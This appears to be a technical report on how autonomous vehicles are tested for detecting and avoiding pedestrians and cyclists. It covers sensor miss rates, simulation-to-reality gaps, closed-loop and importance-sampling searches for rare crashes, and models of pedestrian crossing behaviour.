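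A cyclist's shape changes even more with the viewing angle than a pedestrian's. From the side, both wheels and the frame are visible, but from directly ahead or behind, a cyclist is a narrow upright figure with little of the bicycle visible. A detector trained mainly on side views could therefore do badly at detecting a cyclist the vehicle is about to overtake. To check this, testers would have to split the miss rates for cyclists by angle, as Khoshkdahan and colleagues did for pedestrians.

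Clothing also matters, sometimes in unexpected ways. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes a night-time track test in which three 2023 cars drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult dummy crossing the road. The figures are the average reduction in speed on low beams, first with no street lighting and then with the federally recommended 20 lux.

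| Dummy's clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0%, 39% | 30%, 84% | 100%, 100% |
| White | 0%, 62% | 38%, 32% | 100%, 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 0%, 0% | 53%, 62% | 100%, 100% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |

The strips were arranged like those on road workers' clothes, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a moving person. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow at all for the dummy wearing them. The Subaru's results show that the task was possible with equipment already on sale. These are emergency-braking systems in human-driven cars, and a track test can't show whether a system failed to detect the dummy or detected it but did not brake. Even so, a dataset with few road workers would be unlikely to expose such a weakness.

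### Do cameras and lidar cover for each other?

Robotaxis usually combine several kinds of sensor, so the miss rates of camera detectors overstate how often robotaxis miss people. Lidar should help most at night. If the sensors failed independently, combining them would remove most misses, just as combining frames would.

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes frames. The camera detector missed 58 percent of pedestrians and the lidar detector missed 51 percent. If these misses were independent, both detectors would miss about 29 percent of pedestrians (0.58 × 0.51). The actual overlap was 37 percent for pedestrians, and it was 46 percent for bicycles. Cameras and lidar both capture little of a person who is far away or mostly hidden.

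These high rates count misses in single frames and include distant objects, so they don't mean that a robotaxi overlooks a third of the people around it. For objects of all kinds, the two detectors both missed 5 percent within 10 m, 20 percent from 10 to 30 m and 58 percent beyond 50 m. The matching rule is also strict for pedestrians. Seen from above, a pedestrian's box is perhaps 0.7 m across, so a position error of 0.4 m is enough to turn a detection into a miss. Some of the bicycles in nuScenes are parked. A system that merges the raw signals may also find people whom neither detector would find alone.

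Merged systems have improved quickly at detecting rare types of people. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) combined lidar and cameras with image models trained on huge collections of internet pictures. On nuScenes, its average precision was 90.7 out of 100 for adults, 72.8 for bicycles, 40.1 for pushchairs and 29.8 for children. Two earlier merged systems scored 5.3 and 8.8 for children.

The score for children is low partly because a detection doesn't count as correct if the child is labelled as an adult. Mislabelling a child is less dangerous than missing one, but it could still matter if the car's software predicts that adults will wait at the kerb. The system is also too slow to run in a moving car, so its scores indicate how well people can be detected from the sensor data, not how well a car can detect them today. Neither study used radar, which also works in the dark.

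### Making artificial sensor data

With so few children and wheelchair users in the recordings, developers also create artificial ones. There are three main methods.

A game engine builds the street from digital models. Designers place a pedestrian model in the scene, and the engine calculates the colour of each pixel from the light, surfaces and camera position. For lidar, it traces simulated laser beams to the first surface they meet. Because the engine stores the position of every object, it can label them exactly without manual work. However, the simulated sensor data is not fully realistic. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), simulators often idealise how sensors behave, and CARLA, a widely used open driving simulator, reproduces only some of lidar's real-world effects.

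Reconstruction starts from a recording of a real drive. In a method called Gaussian splatting, software represents the street as a huge number of soft, coloured blobs and adjusts them until the resulting pictures match the recorded ones. It can then produce views from positions the car never occupied. *Cam2Sim* (2026) describes how to turn a recorded drive into a CARLA scene with reconstructed images. In a test with a camera-based driving model, the car's behaviour was closer to the real runs with these images than with CARLA's ordinary graphics. Reconstruction works less well for surfaces the cameras did not record, such as the far side of a van, and for people, who change shape as they walk.

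Generative world models learn from large amounts of driving video to produce new video, usually guided by a text description, a map or the car's planned movements. They can show a child in a snowstorm without anyone modelling the child or the snow. But they may also blur out a distant pedestrian or add one who isn't in the instructions. The labels are then wrong, and a tester might blame the detector for missing a person who doesn't appear in the video.

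### Measuring the gap to real data

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between what a simulation produces and its real-world counterpart. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) uses the term for differences in sensor data, vehicles' movements and people's behaviour. Simulated sensor data must do more than look realistic to people, because a detector may respond to details they don't notice.

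One way to measure the gap is to train a detector on artificial data and test it on real data. In an experiment reported in *NeuralSRender* (2026), researchers rendered driving scenes in CARLA and used a video-generating network to make them look more real. They guided the network with information from the renderer, such as the distance and basic colour of each surface, to keep it faithful to the scene. They trained the same detector, YOLOv8, on each version and tested it without further training on nuImages, a set of real street photographs. They also trained a model to label every pixel by type, such as road or person, and tested it on real photographs from the Cityscapes dataset.

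| Training video | Detection score | Pixel-labelling score |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA's own graphics | 35.1 | 32.4 |
| Generated, guided by colour only | 38.1 | 37.6 |
| Generated, guided by distance only | 30.9 | 37.4 |
| Generated, guided by edges only | 37.4 | 35.2 |
| Generated, full method | 40.6 | 40.8 |

The detection score is average precision with the usual overlap threshold of 0.5, and the other score is the average overlap between predicted and true areas. The full method improved them by 5.5 and 8.4 points. But when distance was the only guide for generating the video, the detector did worse than with CARLA's plain graphics, perhaps because the network could change the appearance of small objects too freely. The scores combine all types of object, so the gain for pedestrians could be larger or smaller. The comparison also lacks a detector trained on real photographs, so it does not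 show how much of the gap remains.

This kind of experiment is most useful to people who want artificial training data. A tester, by contrast, already has a detector and needs to know whether it will miss the same people in the simulator as on the street. The direct way to check is to render a copy of a real scene from the same camera position and run the detector on both.

*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) uses this method with KITTI recordings and Virtual KITTI 2, which copies some of those recordings frame by frame. The paper compares how fixed models steer and mark lanes and drivable road, but does not cover pedestrians.

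For pedestrians, the comparison would have to be made person by person, because the miss rates can match even when the detector misses different people. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 100 people in the real images and 20 of their 100 rendered copies. If it misses only five of the same people in both sets, the simulator has failed to reproduce 15 of the 20 real misses and has added 15 that didn't occur in the real images. Engineers who relied on the simulator would spend most of their time fixing faults that don't exist on the road.

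Averages can hide large errors in lidar data too. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the simulated distance to an obstacle was wrong by 11 cm on average but by 107 cm at worst. Simulated camera images matched the real ones poorly. Mixing real and simulated input brought both the lidar and the camera data closer to reality.

Some disagreement may come from the simulator's randomness, since the same simulated test can end differently when repeated. Testers therefore need to run each rendered scene several times before attributing a difference to the graphics.

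## How does a simulator test the vehicle's response and find the rare dangerous cases?

In a closed-loop run, the driving software drives through a simulated street, so testers can see whether a missed or late detection would lead to a collision. They can repeat a dangerous encounter thousands of times with small variations and search for those that end in a collision. They can also estimate how often such collisions would happen in real traffic, but that estimate depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

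### One closed-loop run

A full closed-loop run usually needs three programs: a traffic simulator that moves the other road users, a physics simulator that models the car and its sensors, and the driving software under test. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe such a set-up at the University of Michigan in *TeraSim*, which is also the name of their traffic simulator. They connected it to the driving simulator CARLA and to Autoware, an open-source AV system. In one of their scenarios, the car approaches a small junction on a green light and a pedestrian runs across against the red. The run goes like this:

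1. CARLA places the car on the map and reports its position and speed.
2. TeraSim moves the pedestrian and everyone else forward by a fraction of a second. It takes the car's position into account, so people can react to the car.
3. CARLA adds these road users to the scene and calculates what the car's sensors would register.
4. Autoware looks for objects in the sensor data, plans a response and sends commands to the accelerator, brakes and steering.
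5. CARLA applies the commands to its model of the car and works out the car's new position and speed.
6. The cycle repeats until the car has passed the junction or hit someone.

The testers record whether the car hit anyone and at what speed, along with measures such as post-encroachment time (PET) and time to collision. They can also record when the car began to brake and how hard, because braking too late and braking too gently need different repairs.

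The model of the car also affects the result. A simple model moves the car exactly as the software commands, while a detailed one includes tyre grip and the delay before the brakes take effect. The simple model is good enough for a car that slows gently, but it overstates how well a car can brake hard on a wet road.

Liu, Wang and colleagues, also at Michigan, ran each case three times because identical runs can end differently. They counted a case as a failure if any of its runs ended in a collision (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, 2026).

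### Object lists and sensor data

In many tests, the simulator leaves out the sensors and gives the driving software a list of objects with the exact position, speed and type of each. This is much faster than generating camera images and lidar points, and it isolates faults in prediction and planning, because sensor errors cannot have caused a collision.

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware in this way. In 33 cases, a pedestrian walking along the roadside suddenly began to cross away from a crosswalk. The car's normal speed was only 18 km/h, and it could have avoided a collision in every case by braking, but it hit the pedestrian in 79 percent of them. In the other 21 percent, it left too small a margin as it approached. In 50 cases with a pedestrian on a crosswalk, the car never hit anyone. It was more often too cautious, and in 93 percent of those runs it waited at least two seconds after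 the pedestrian had cleared its path.

The contrast suggests that the software relied heavily on marked crossings, as Uber's did in Tempe, although the pedestrians away from the crosswalk also gave less warning. Current systems can handle some cases of this kind. On a real track, a Tesla running its driver-assistance software stopped for a child dummy in all five cases that Liu and colleagues tried.

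A simulation that uses an object list cannot show whether the car would have overlooked or misidentified someone. In such a simulation of the Tempe crash, the list would have labelled the woman a pedestrian throughout, and the car might have stopped.

Simulating sensor data tests the whole chain from detection to braking, but it takes more computing, and the simulated data may differ from real data in ways that affect detection. The extra computing influences which software researchers search for faults. Wang and colleagues used the complete Autoware system for a comparison with 20 runs per setting. For a search that needed thousands of runs, they used a simple controller built into CARLA because it could run large batches automatically.

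As a compromise, Piazzoni and colleagues added errors to the object list, such as wrong positions or missing people. This is nearly as fast as using a perfect list, but it helps only if the errors resemble the real detector's, including long runs of misses.

### Replaying a recorded drive

Testers can also replay a recorded drive with new software controlling the car. The other road users follow their recorded paths, so their movements are realistic, but they cannot react to anything the new software does.

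Suppose the recorded car slowed for a zebra crossing, and a man stepped out because he saw it slow. If the new software brakes a second later, the replayed man still steps out at the same moment, and the car may hit him. A real man would probably have waited, so the replay shows a collision that would not have happened. Replay can also hide a danger. If a cyclist waited for the car to pass in the recording, she will still wait when the new software slows down for her, so the test cannot show what would happen if she set off just as the car began to move again.

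The mismatch grows quickly. If the recorded car held its speed and the new software brakes at 1 m/s², the simulated car is half a metre behind the recorded position after one second and 8 m behind after four. Replay is therefore most useful for the first second or two after the two drives diverge. For longer encounters, testers need a model of how the other person would respond, so Schwall and colleagues added models of human reactions to Waymo's replays.

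Some researchers replay the car's recorded movements instead of those of the other road users. *SaFeR* (2026) generates dangerous manoeuvres by another vehicle and first tries them on a car that just follows its recorded path. A collision at this stage shows that the manoeuvre creates a conflict, but a driving system might have avoided the collision.

### Euro NCAP scenarios in software

The simulator that He and colleagues built at Purdue University is far simpler than the one in Michigan. The user sets up the road and the road users, chooses how the car senses and plans, then scores each run for safety, efficiency and comfort. Each vulnerable road user is a moving point inside a circle, which has a radius of 0.5 m for a pedestrian. The points follow fixed paths whatever the car does, as Euro NCAP's dummies do.

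The car's sensor has a range of 20 m and a 120-degree field of view. The planner switches between cruising, slowing early and emergency braking, and the user can turn the roadside radio link on or off.

The framework follows Euro NCAP's test protocol, but none of the published runs includes a bicycle. An e-scooter replaces the cyclist in the scenario where the car approaches from behind. In the third scenario, a motorcyclist crosses the path of a turning car. Each of the three scores runs from 0 to 1, and a collision sets them all to zero.

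| Scenario | Radio link | Safety | Efficiency | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian crosses | On | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| E-scooter ahead | Off | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| E-scooter ahead | On | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Motorcyclist crosses | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motorcyclist crosses | On | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The starting positions explain the collision with the pedestrian. The car was about 18 m away when its sensor detected the pedestrian, and stopping from 15 m/s takes 16 m even with immediate braking at 7 m/s². The radio warning prevented this collision but added a lot of time, resulting in an efficiency score of 0.27. It made almost no difference with the e-scooter.

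The study reports one set of scores per setting, so it shows that an early warning can prevent a collision, but not how often. The onboard sensor also never misses or misidentifies anyone within its range. The framework is therefore most useful for quickly comparing planners before testing them in a more realistic simulator.

### Searching for dangerous cases

The simplest way to find failures is to test a grid, meaning every combination of several chosen values for each parameter. Euro NCAP's hidden-child test has 36 combinations of speed, impact point and light. A grid of six parameters with ten values each would have a million. At 20 seconds per run, these would take one computer 231 days, and the grid could still miss a failure that occurs only between the chosen values.

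Liu and colleagues reduced the number of runs by sorting cases by how hard the car would have to brake. For a crossing pedestrian, low-risk cases need braking of 0.33 to 1.96 m/s², medium-risk cases up to 3.78 and high-risk cases up to 7.06, which is about the limit on a dry road. They left out cases that needed almost no braking and cases where no car could avoid a collision, and spaced the rest more closely as the risk rose.

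The team's *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains the statistics. The number of cases is meant to give 95 percent confidence in a car that passes them all. But the calculation assumes a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. This may not be true of software based on neural networks, which can fail when a case changes very slightly.

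Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose the next run. A statistical model estimates the outcome for settings that the testers haven't tried, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. The next run uses a setting for which the estimated outcome is dangerous or the estimate is highly uncertain.

Wang and colleagues used this method to look for close calls with 100 simulated pedestrians, who differed in traits such as walking speed and perception. For each pedestrian, they used about 60 runs to search for the smallest PET, varying the car's time to arrival between 6 and 18 seconds. Only eight pedestrians ever had a PET below 1.5 seconds, mostly when the car was 6 to 10 seconds away, and even those eight did not have such a low PET every time. A tester who tried a few average pedestrians could easily have missed them. The researchers acknowledge that a grid search would also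 have worked, because they varied only one parameter. Bayesian optimisation saves more runs when several parameters vary.

The researchers then tuned the distance at which the car starts an emergency stop. They did this separately with the eight close calls, with eight random encounters and with an exaggerated "jaywalker" who may suddenly dash, freeze or turn back. They tested each version on the 100 pedestrians, using the most dangerous timing found for each.

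| Encounters used for tuning | Smallest PET | Runs with abrupt braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Close calls | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random encounters | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Exaggerated jaywalker | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning the car against the jaywalker made it too cautious. It kept post-encroachment time (PET) above 1.5 seconds but lost five times as much time as the car tuned on close calls. This is a good reason not to tune a car against behavior that real pedestrians hardly ever show. However, the success of the car tuned on close calls is less surprising than it looks, because the eight encounters used to tune it were also among the 100 used to test it.

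Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to cause a collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph (40 km/h). At each step, the search controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements. Every unusual action lowered the score, and ending the run without a collision lowered it much more, so the highest score went to the collision that required the least unusual behaviour.

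In one scenario, the pedestrian kept walking and the car hit them because its software ignored people until they were in the road. To correct this fault, the researchers suggest making the car look beyond the kerb. In the other two scenarios, a pedestrian turned towards the car, and the researchers blamed the pedestrian. To find more faults engineers can fix, they propose searching only for collisions that are the car's responsibility, which would require a formal definition of blame. Which collisions counted as "most likely" also depended on a crude model in which pedestrians hold their course on average and take no notice of the car.

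Other researchers train an adversary by reinforcement learning. For example, a simulated pedestrian that is rewarded for collisions learns over many attempts to step out at the worst moment. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review carried out with people who test these systems in industry, practitioners considered such a pedestrian useful for adding scenarios but were not using one.

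In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead trained a driver model and a pedestrian model to avoid collisions. The models first learned from 336 risky encounters at real junctions and then practised in CARLA. When a collision was less than five seconds away, they took over from CARLA's standard controls and tried to avoid it. The team generated 198,157 encounters this way, but at only two locations with four crossing directions each, so the encounters vary far more in timing than in location.

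Newer methods steer a generative model of traffic towards a crash or use a large language model to write the paths that lead to one. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) warns that existing simulations of dangerous events can be biased in how people behave, how they move and how often each kind of event occurs. Bias in how often events occur is a particular problem when estimating a failure rate.

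### From a biased search to a failure rate

If half the runs in a search end in a collision, the car may be dangerous, or the search may just be good at finding trouble. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each collision a weight according to how common the encounter is in real traffic:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ)·p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

- N is the number of runs.
- xᵢ is the encounter in run number i, including its speeds, distances and timing.
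- f(xᵢ) is 1 if the run ends in a collision and 0 if it does not.
- p(xᵢ) is the probability of that encounter in natural traffic.
- q(xᵢ) is the probability that the search chooses it.
- Σ means adding up the results of all N runs.

The weight is p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), which is how often encounter xᵢ happens naturally divided by how often the search chooses it. If the search chooses an encounter 1,000 times as often as it happens naturally, a collision in that encounter counts as a thousandth of a collision.

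Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van in one of every 100,000 encounters, and the software hits the child in one of every ten such cases. If the software never fails otherwise, its failure rate is one in a million encounters. A plain simulation would include the child as rarely as real traffic does. With importance sampling, the tester could put the child in half the runs and give each collision a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The table shows the average results.

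| | Plain simulation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 million | 2,000 |
| Runs with the child | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Collisions | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of each collision | 1 | 0.00002 |
| Estimated failure rate | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Time on one computer at 20 seconds per run | 63 years | 11 hours |

Both estimates would typically be off by about 10 percent, but importance sampling needs 50,000 times fewer runs. Nearly all the runs in the plain simulation are encounters in which nothing goes wrong.

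The saving is this large only because the tester knew where the danger was. Suppose the software has a second, unsuspected fault that makes it hit someone in one of every 500,000 ordinary encounters. The true failure rate is then about three in a million. But the 1,000 ordinary runs have only a 0.2 percent chance of including such a collision, so the estimate would almost always stay near one in a million. If one did occur, its weight of 2 would push the estimate up to about one in a thousand.

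Testers often use a stand-in model of the vehicle to choose the dangerous encounters. If the real vehicle has weaknesses that the stand-in lacks, the search will rarely test them and may underestimate the crash rate. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), Yang, Bai and colleagues address this problem by using several stand-ins and adjusting the mix as results come in. They tested the method on overtaking manoeuvres, not on encounters with pedestrians.

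### Crash rates from simulated traffic

Other road users make many decisions during a simulated drive, and the run's total weight is the product of p/q for every decision the search alters. If the search altered everyone's behaviour at every step, the weights would vary so much that a few runs could dominate the estimate. The Michigan team therefore alters only the most dangerous vehicle's behaviour, and only at critical moments.

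Shuo Feng and colleagues drew wide attention to this approach with a 2023 study in *Nature*. They used the critical moments in traffic data to train virtual vehicles, then had a real AV drive among them on test tracks. University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) puts the saving at a factor of 1,000 in its headline, but its text gives 99.99 percent fewer miles, or a factor of 10,000. Sun and colleagues give a range of 1,000 to 100,000. The virtual opponents were vehicles, so the study does not show that testing with pedestrians or cyclists would bring a similar saving.

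In their 2026 tests, Liu and colleagues let Autoware drive about 3,500 simulated laps of a small town, again giving it a list of objects instead of sensor data. They estimated a crash rate of 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the average human rate. This shows that the method can produce a rate for a complete driving system, but the test was not demanding, because a plain simulation could also have measured a rate of about one crash every 330 miles. Importance sampling is needed much more for an AV as safe as a human driver, which would crash about once every 330,000 miles.

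TeraSim can also make simulated pedestrians and cyclists behave dangerously. But Liu and colleagues describe their search in terms of other vehicles, and the crashes they show are all between vehicles, so their crash rate is weak evidence about the danger to pedestrians. The 79 percent collision rate away from crosswalks is also a poor measure of that danger, because the researchers chose those cases for their difficulty.

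### Where the natural frequencies come from

The main weakness of importance sampling is that the estimated failure rate is only as accurate as the assumed natural frequencies, p. If children run out from behind vans in one of every 20,000 encounters instead of one in 100,000, the true failure rate in the example is five in a million. More runs would not reveal the mistake, because they only make the estimate more precise.

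Researchers usually estimate p from recordings of traffic, which contain very few dangerous encounters. For vehicles, they can check the result against crash statistics. Liu and colleagues give each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle, then adjust the chances of different errors until the simulated crashes resemble those in police records. Their simulated human drivers have 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. The match is encouraging but weak evidence that the simulation is realistic, because the team tuned it to match the records.

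The same adjustment would be harder for pedestrians and cyclists, since nobody has counted how often drivers encounter them. A simulation that has too few encounters and makes each one too dangerous could still produce the right number of pedestrian crashes. Its results would then be misleading for an AV that handles those encounters differently from a human driver.

The natural frequencies also vary by place and time of day, and AVs may change them. If people learn that robotaxis always stop, more may step out with little warning. Testers can account for some of this uncertainty by repeating the calculation with several plausible values of p and reporting the range of results. The simulated collisions remain useful even if the rate is wrong, because engineers can examine each one and fix its cause.

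### What developers disclose

In its announcement of the World Model, a system that generates simulated drives, Waymo (2026) reports that its software has driven billions of miles in virtual worlds. The World Model produces both camera and lidar data, so it can test detection as well as planning. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, place other road users in the scene and alter their behaviour. They can also rerun a recorded drive to check, for example, whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. If the rerun takes a different route, the World Model generates the views that the original cameras did not capture.

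The announcement has little about ordinary pedestrians and cyclists. Its examples include an elephant, a tornado and a pedestrian dressed as a *T. rex*. It doesn't give the number of simulated encounters with people on foot or on bicycles, how Waymo chose them or how many ended in a collision. Without this information, readers can learn little about safety from the billions of virtual miles, because a billion miles of empty road would be a weaker test than a few thousand well-chosen encounters.

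Liu and colleagues also looked at what Cruise and Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, had published about their safety testing. They found that all three companies' disclosures were limited and that the details of their test procedures were largely inaccessible. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge a developer's simulated results, even when the simulations are good. Outsiders would need to know at least whether the software received sensor data or an object list, whether the simulated people could react, and where the assumed frequencies came from.

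## How are simulated pedestrians and cyclists made to behave like people?

A closed-loop simulator needs a model of how each pedestrian and cyclist moves, and the choice of model can determine whether a vehicle passes its test. Wang and colleagues sent the same simulated cars towards the same zebra crossing with two kinds of simulated pedestrian, and the cars repeatedly hit one kind but never the other.

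### Scripts and social forces

The simplest simulated pedestrian follows a script, walking along a path at a speed set by the user, whatever the traffic does. The default walker in CARLA is a little more flexible. It receives a destination and a maximum speed, finds a route and makes simple moves to avoid anything close by. But it doesn't predict where a car will be or judge whether a gap is long enough, so it may step into the road when almost any real person would wait.

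Other models add rules for crossing, such as checking the near lane before stepping out and the far lane while crossing. *Intend-Wait-Cross* (2022) criticises earlier models of this kind for estimating gaps too simply and for using rigid decision steps that suit only specific situations.

Social-force models treat pedestrians as if their goals pulled them and obstacles pushed them away. The classic version comes from Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* (1995). In simplified form, a pedestrian's acceleration is

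dv/dt = (v₀e − v)/τ + Σ f(people) + Σ f(walls) + Σ f(attractions) + random variation

- v is the pedestrian's present velocity.
- v₀ is the speed the pedestrian would like to walk at, and e is the direction of the destination.
- τ is the time the pedestrian takes to adjust, 0.5 seconds in the original simulations.
- Each f is a push away from another person or a wall, or a pull towards something such as a friend or a shop window.

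The average desired speed was 1.34 m/s, so someone standing still would start accelerating at 1.34/0.5, or 2.7 m/s². The push from a wall r metres away was 50·e^(−r/0.2) m/s², which is 0.3 m/s² at 1 m and 4.1 m/s² at 0.5 m. A pedestrian heading straight for the wall would stop about 0.6 m from it, where the push and the pull balance.

Simulated crowds that follow these rules form lanes when people walk in opposite directions, and the two sides take turns at a narrow door, as real crowds do. The original model had no cars, however, so it did not cover crossing a road in traffic. Developers can add a force that pushes pedestrians away from vehicles, but simulated pedestrians then edge back from traffic, whereas real ones pick a gap and cross. Helbing and Molnár meant the model for routine, almost automatic movement and left more complex choices to models of decision-making. Some simulators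 therefore use social forces only for walking and a separate model for the decision to cross.

### Which gaps people accept

A gap-acceptance model gives the probability p that a pedestrian will cross before the next car arrives. It usually has the logistic form

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−V))

where V measures how attractive the gap is. When V is zero, half of people cross.

Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic*, base V on how quickly the car's image grows in the pedestrian's eye. For a car of width w and speed v at a distance Z, the growth rate in radians per second is

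g = w·v / (Z² + w²/4)

They fitted the model to the choices of 60 people in virtual reality, which gave

V = −2.14·ln(g) − 9.95

Suppose a car 1.95 m wide is approaching at 30 mph (48 km/h) and is 3 seconds away, which puts it at a distance of 40 m. Its image grows at 0.016 radians per second, so V is −1.12 and p is 25 percent. If the car is 4 seconds away, p is 53 percent. The same formula gives these probabilities for other speeds:

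| Car's speed | Car is 3 seconds away | Car is 4 seconds away |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 18% | 43% |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 25% | 53% |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 31% | 61% |

When two cars will arrive at the same time, people are more willing to cross in front of the faster one, because it is farther away and its image grows more slowly. They do this even though the faster car would injure them more severely if it hit them. The participants' actual choices showed the same pattern, which a model based only on the time until the car arrives would not reproduce.

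In steady traffic, people also compare gaps. When a stream of cars left three gaps of 3 seconds in a row, pedestrians accepted the first 27.9 percent of the time, the second 10.5 percent and the third 8.1 percent. In an extended version of the model, the odds of crossing are 72 percent lower if a pedestrian has already turned down an equally good gap, and 39 percent lower if the next gap looks at least as good as the present one. Part of the drop in acceptance may simply be because the bolder participants had already crossed.

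It is less clear whether waiting makes people bolder. Mansour Khaki and Mohammadnazar filmed 277 pedestrians at a crossing in Tehran and found that the odds of accepting a gap fell by about 9 percent with each second of waiting (*A probabilistic model for pedestrian gap acceptance behavior at uncontrolled midblock crosswalks*, 2021). *Wait or cross?* (2026) lists earlier field studies, including one in India that also found people less willing to cross after a long wait and one in another Iranian city that found them more willing. A developer who copies the effect from a single site could therefore get its direction wrong.

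Most gap-acceptance models also end when the person steps out, so they don't describe someone who, halfway across, sees that the car isn't slowing and runs or turns back.

### Modelling perception and decisions

COMMOTIONS, a model from the University of Leeds, covers the whole encounter by simulating how people might perceive, weigh up and revise their choices. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, combined several psychological theories to build it. A simulated pedestrian repeats these steps many times during an encounter:

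1. It receives an inexact measurement of the car's position and combines this with earlier ones to estimate the car's position and speed.
2. For each possible change in walking speed, it estimates the benefit of going first and of going second. Progress counts in favour, and effort counts against.
3. It estimates how likely the driver is to give way, based on the car's movement and on what would suit the driver.
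4. It combines these estimates into a value for each action.
5. It averages the values over time and changes its speed only when another action is clearly better than carrying on.

Step 4 uses a weighted sum:

value of action a = Σ P(b|a)·V(a|b)

Here b is something the driver might do, P(b|a) is its probability if the pedestrian takes action a, and V(a|b) is how well that combination would turn out for the pedestrian. Suppose stepping out is worth 0.5 if the driver gives way and −1 if not, and waiting is worth 0. If the driver has an 80 percent chance of giving way, stepping out is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the pedestrian steps out. At 60 percent it is worth −0.1, so the pedestrian waits. The probability depends on the pedestrian's own action because a driver may be more likely to stop for someone who has started to move.

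The researchers wanted the model to reproduce five behaviours seen in real traffic. Pedestrians hesitate in front of both yielding and non-yielding cars, and they often start to cross before a yielding car has fully stopped. Drivers sometimes speed up to claim priority, or stop well short of the crossing to encourage a pedestrian to cross. Simpler versions produced some of these behaviours, but only a version with all the main parts produced all five.

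Of the versions that produced the other four behaviours, only those with errors added to the pedestrians' perception also made them hesitate in front of cars that were not giving way. If a pedestrian might misjudge a car's arrival time by half a second, overestimating it could be fatal, while underestimating it only means a short wait. So the pedestrian does better to slow down until they can see more clearly what the car is doing.

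Markkula and colleagues also compared the model with human behaviour in two experiments. It reproduced the timing of 7,200 crossing decisions, in which some people went early and others waited until a yielding car had almost stopped. It also predicted well who would go first in 1,280 encounters between pairs of people, one driving and one walking. The second comparison is the stronger evidence, because the researchers had used the first to choose between versions of the model. However, with some settings, a simulated person can get stuck at a standstill, and simulated drivers speed up less than real ones do to claim priority.

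### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a simulated pedestrian attempts many crossings and gradually favours the actions that earn the most points. Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) trained one in the CARLA driving simulator for *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*. Their pedestrian detects at most two approaching vehicles per lane, only within 70 m, and perceives them with some error. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses to stop, walk, run or step back, and its body responds about a third of a second later.

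The simulated pedestrian gains 40 points for reaching the other side and loses 120 for being hit. It also loses 0.2 points each second, with small penalties for close passes, running and stepping back. It learned to hesitate and retreat without being programmed to do either, and it did so more often in heavy traffic.

Vehicles hit this pedestrian in 7.5 percent of 10,000 crossings, compared with 23.3 percent of 2,000 for CARLA's default walker. The lower rate is a big improvement but is still far higher than for real people. The test was harsh because the simulated drivers did not give way and the pedestrian could not see traffic lights. The points system probably also contributed. It gave 40 points for crossing and took away 120 for being hit. Counting only these two amounts, the largest in the system, crossing is better than never crossing whenever the risk of being hit is below 25 percent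 (0.75 × 40 = 0.25 × 120). Real people value their lives far more highly than that. An AV tester using this pedestrian would have to separate out the collisions that a sensible person would never have caused.

### Learning from recorded movements

Other models learn from recordings of real people. In an early example, *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Encountering Pedestrians at Unsignalized Crossings* (2017) fitted a statistical model to 2,973 encounters that in-car sensors recorded at a busy crossing in Ann Arbor. A simulator can use such a model to generate new encounters, with combinations of speeds and distances like those in the recordings.

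More recent models use a neural network, which takes everyone's recent positions and estimates where each person might be a moment later. The simulator picks one of the likely positions for each person, moves everyone and repeats. These models can reproduce habits that no programmer thought to include, such as cutting the corner of a crossing.

Models trained on recorded paths learn little about dangerous encounters, because the recordings contain so few. They can also do badly at locations unlike those in the recordings. Another problem is that training usually rewards small average errors. Suppose half the people at a kerb wait and half set off, so that two seconds later they are either at the kerb or 2.8 m into the road. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 1.4 m, where nobody is. Models that output several possible paths avoid this mistake, but Markkula and colleagues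 warn that training for a close match to recorded paths doesn't guarantee humanlike interaction.

### Two kinds of pedestrian at one zebra crossing

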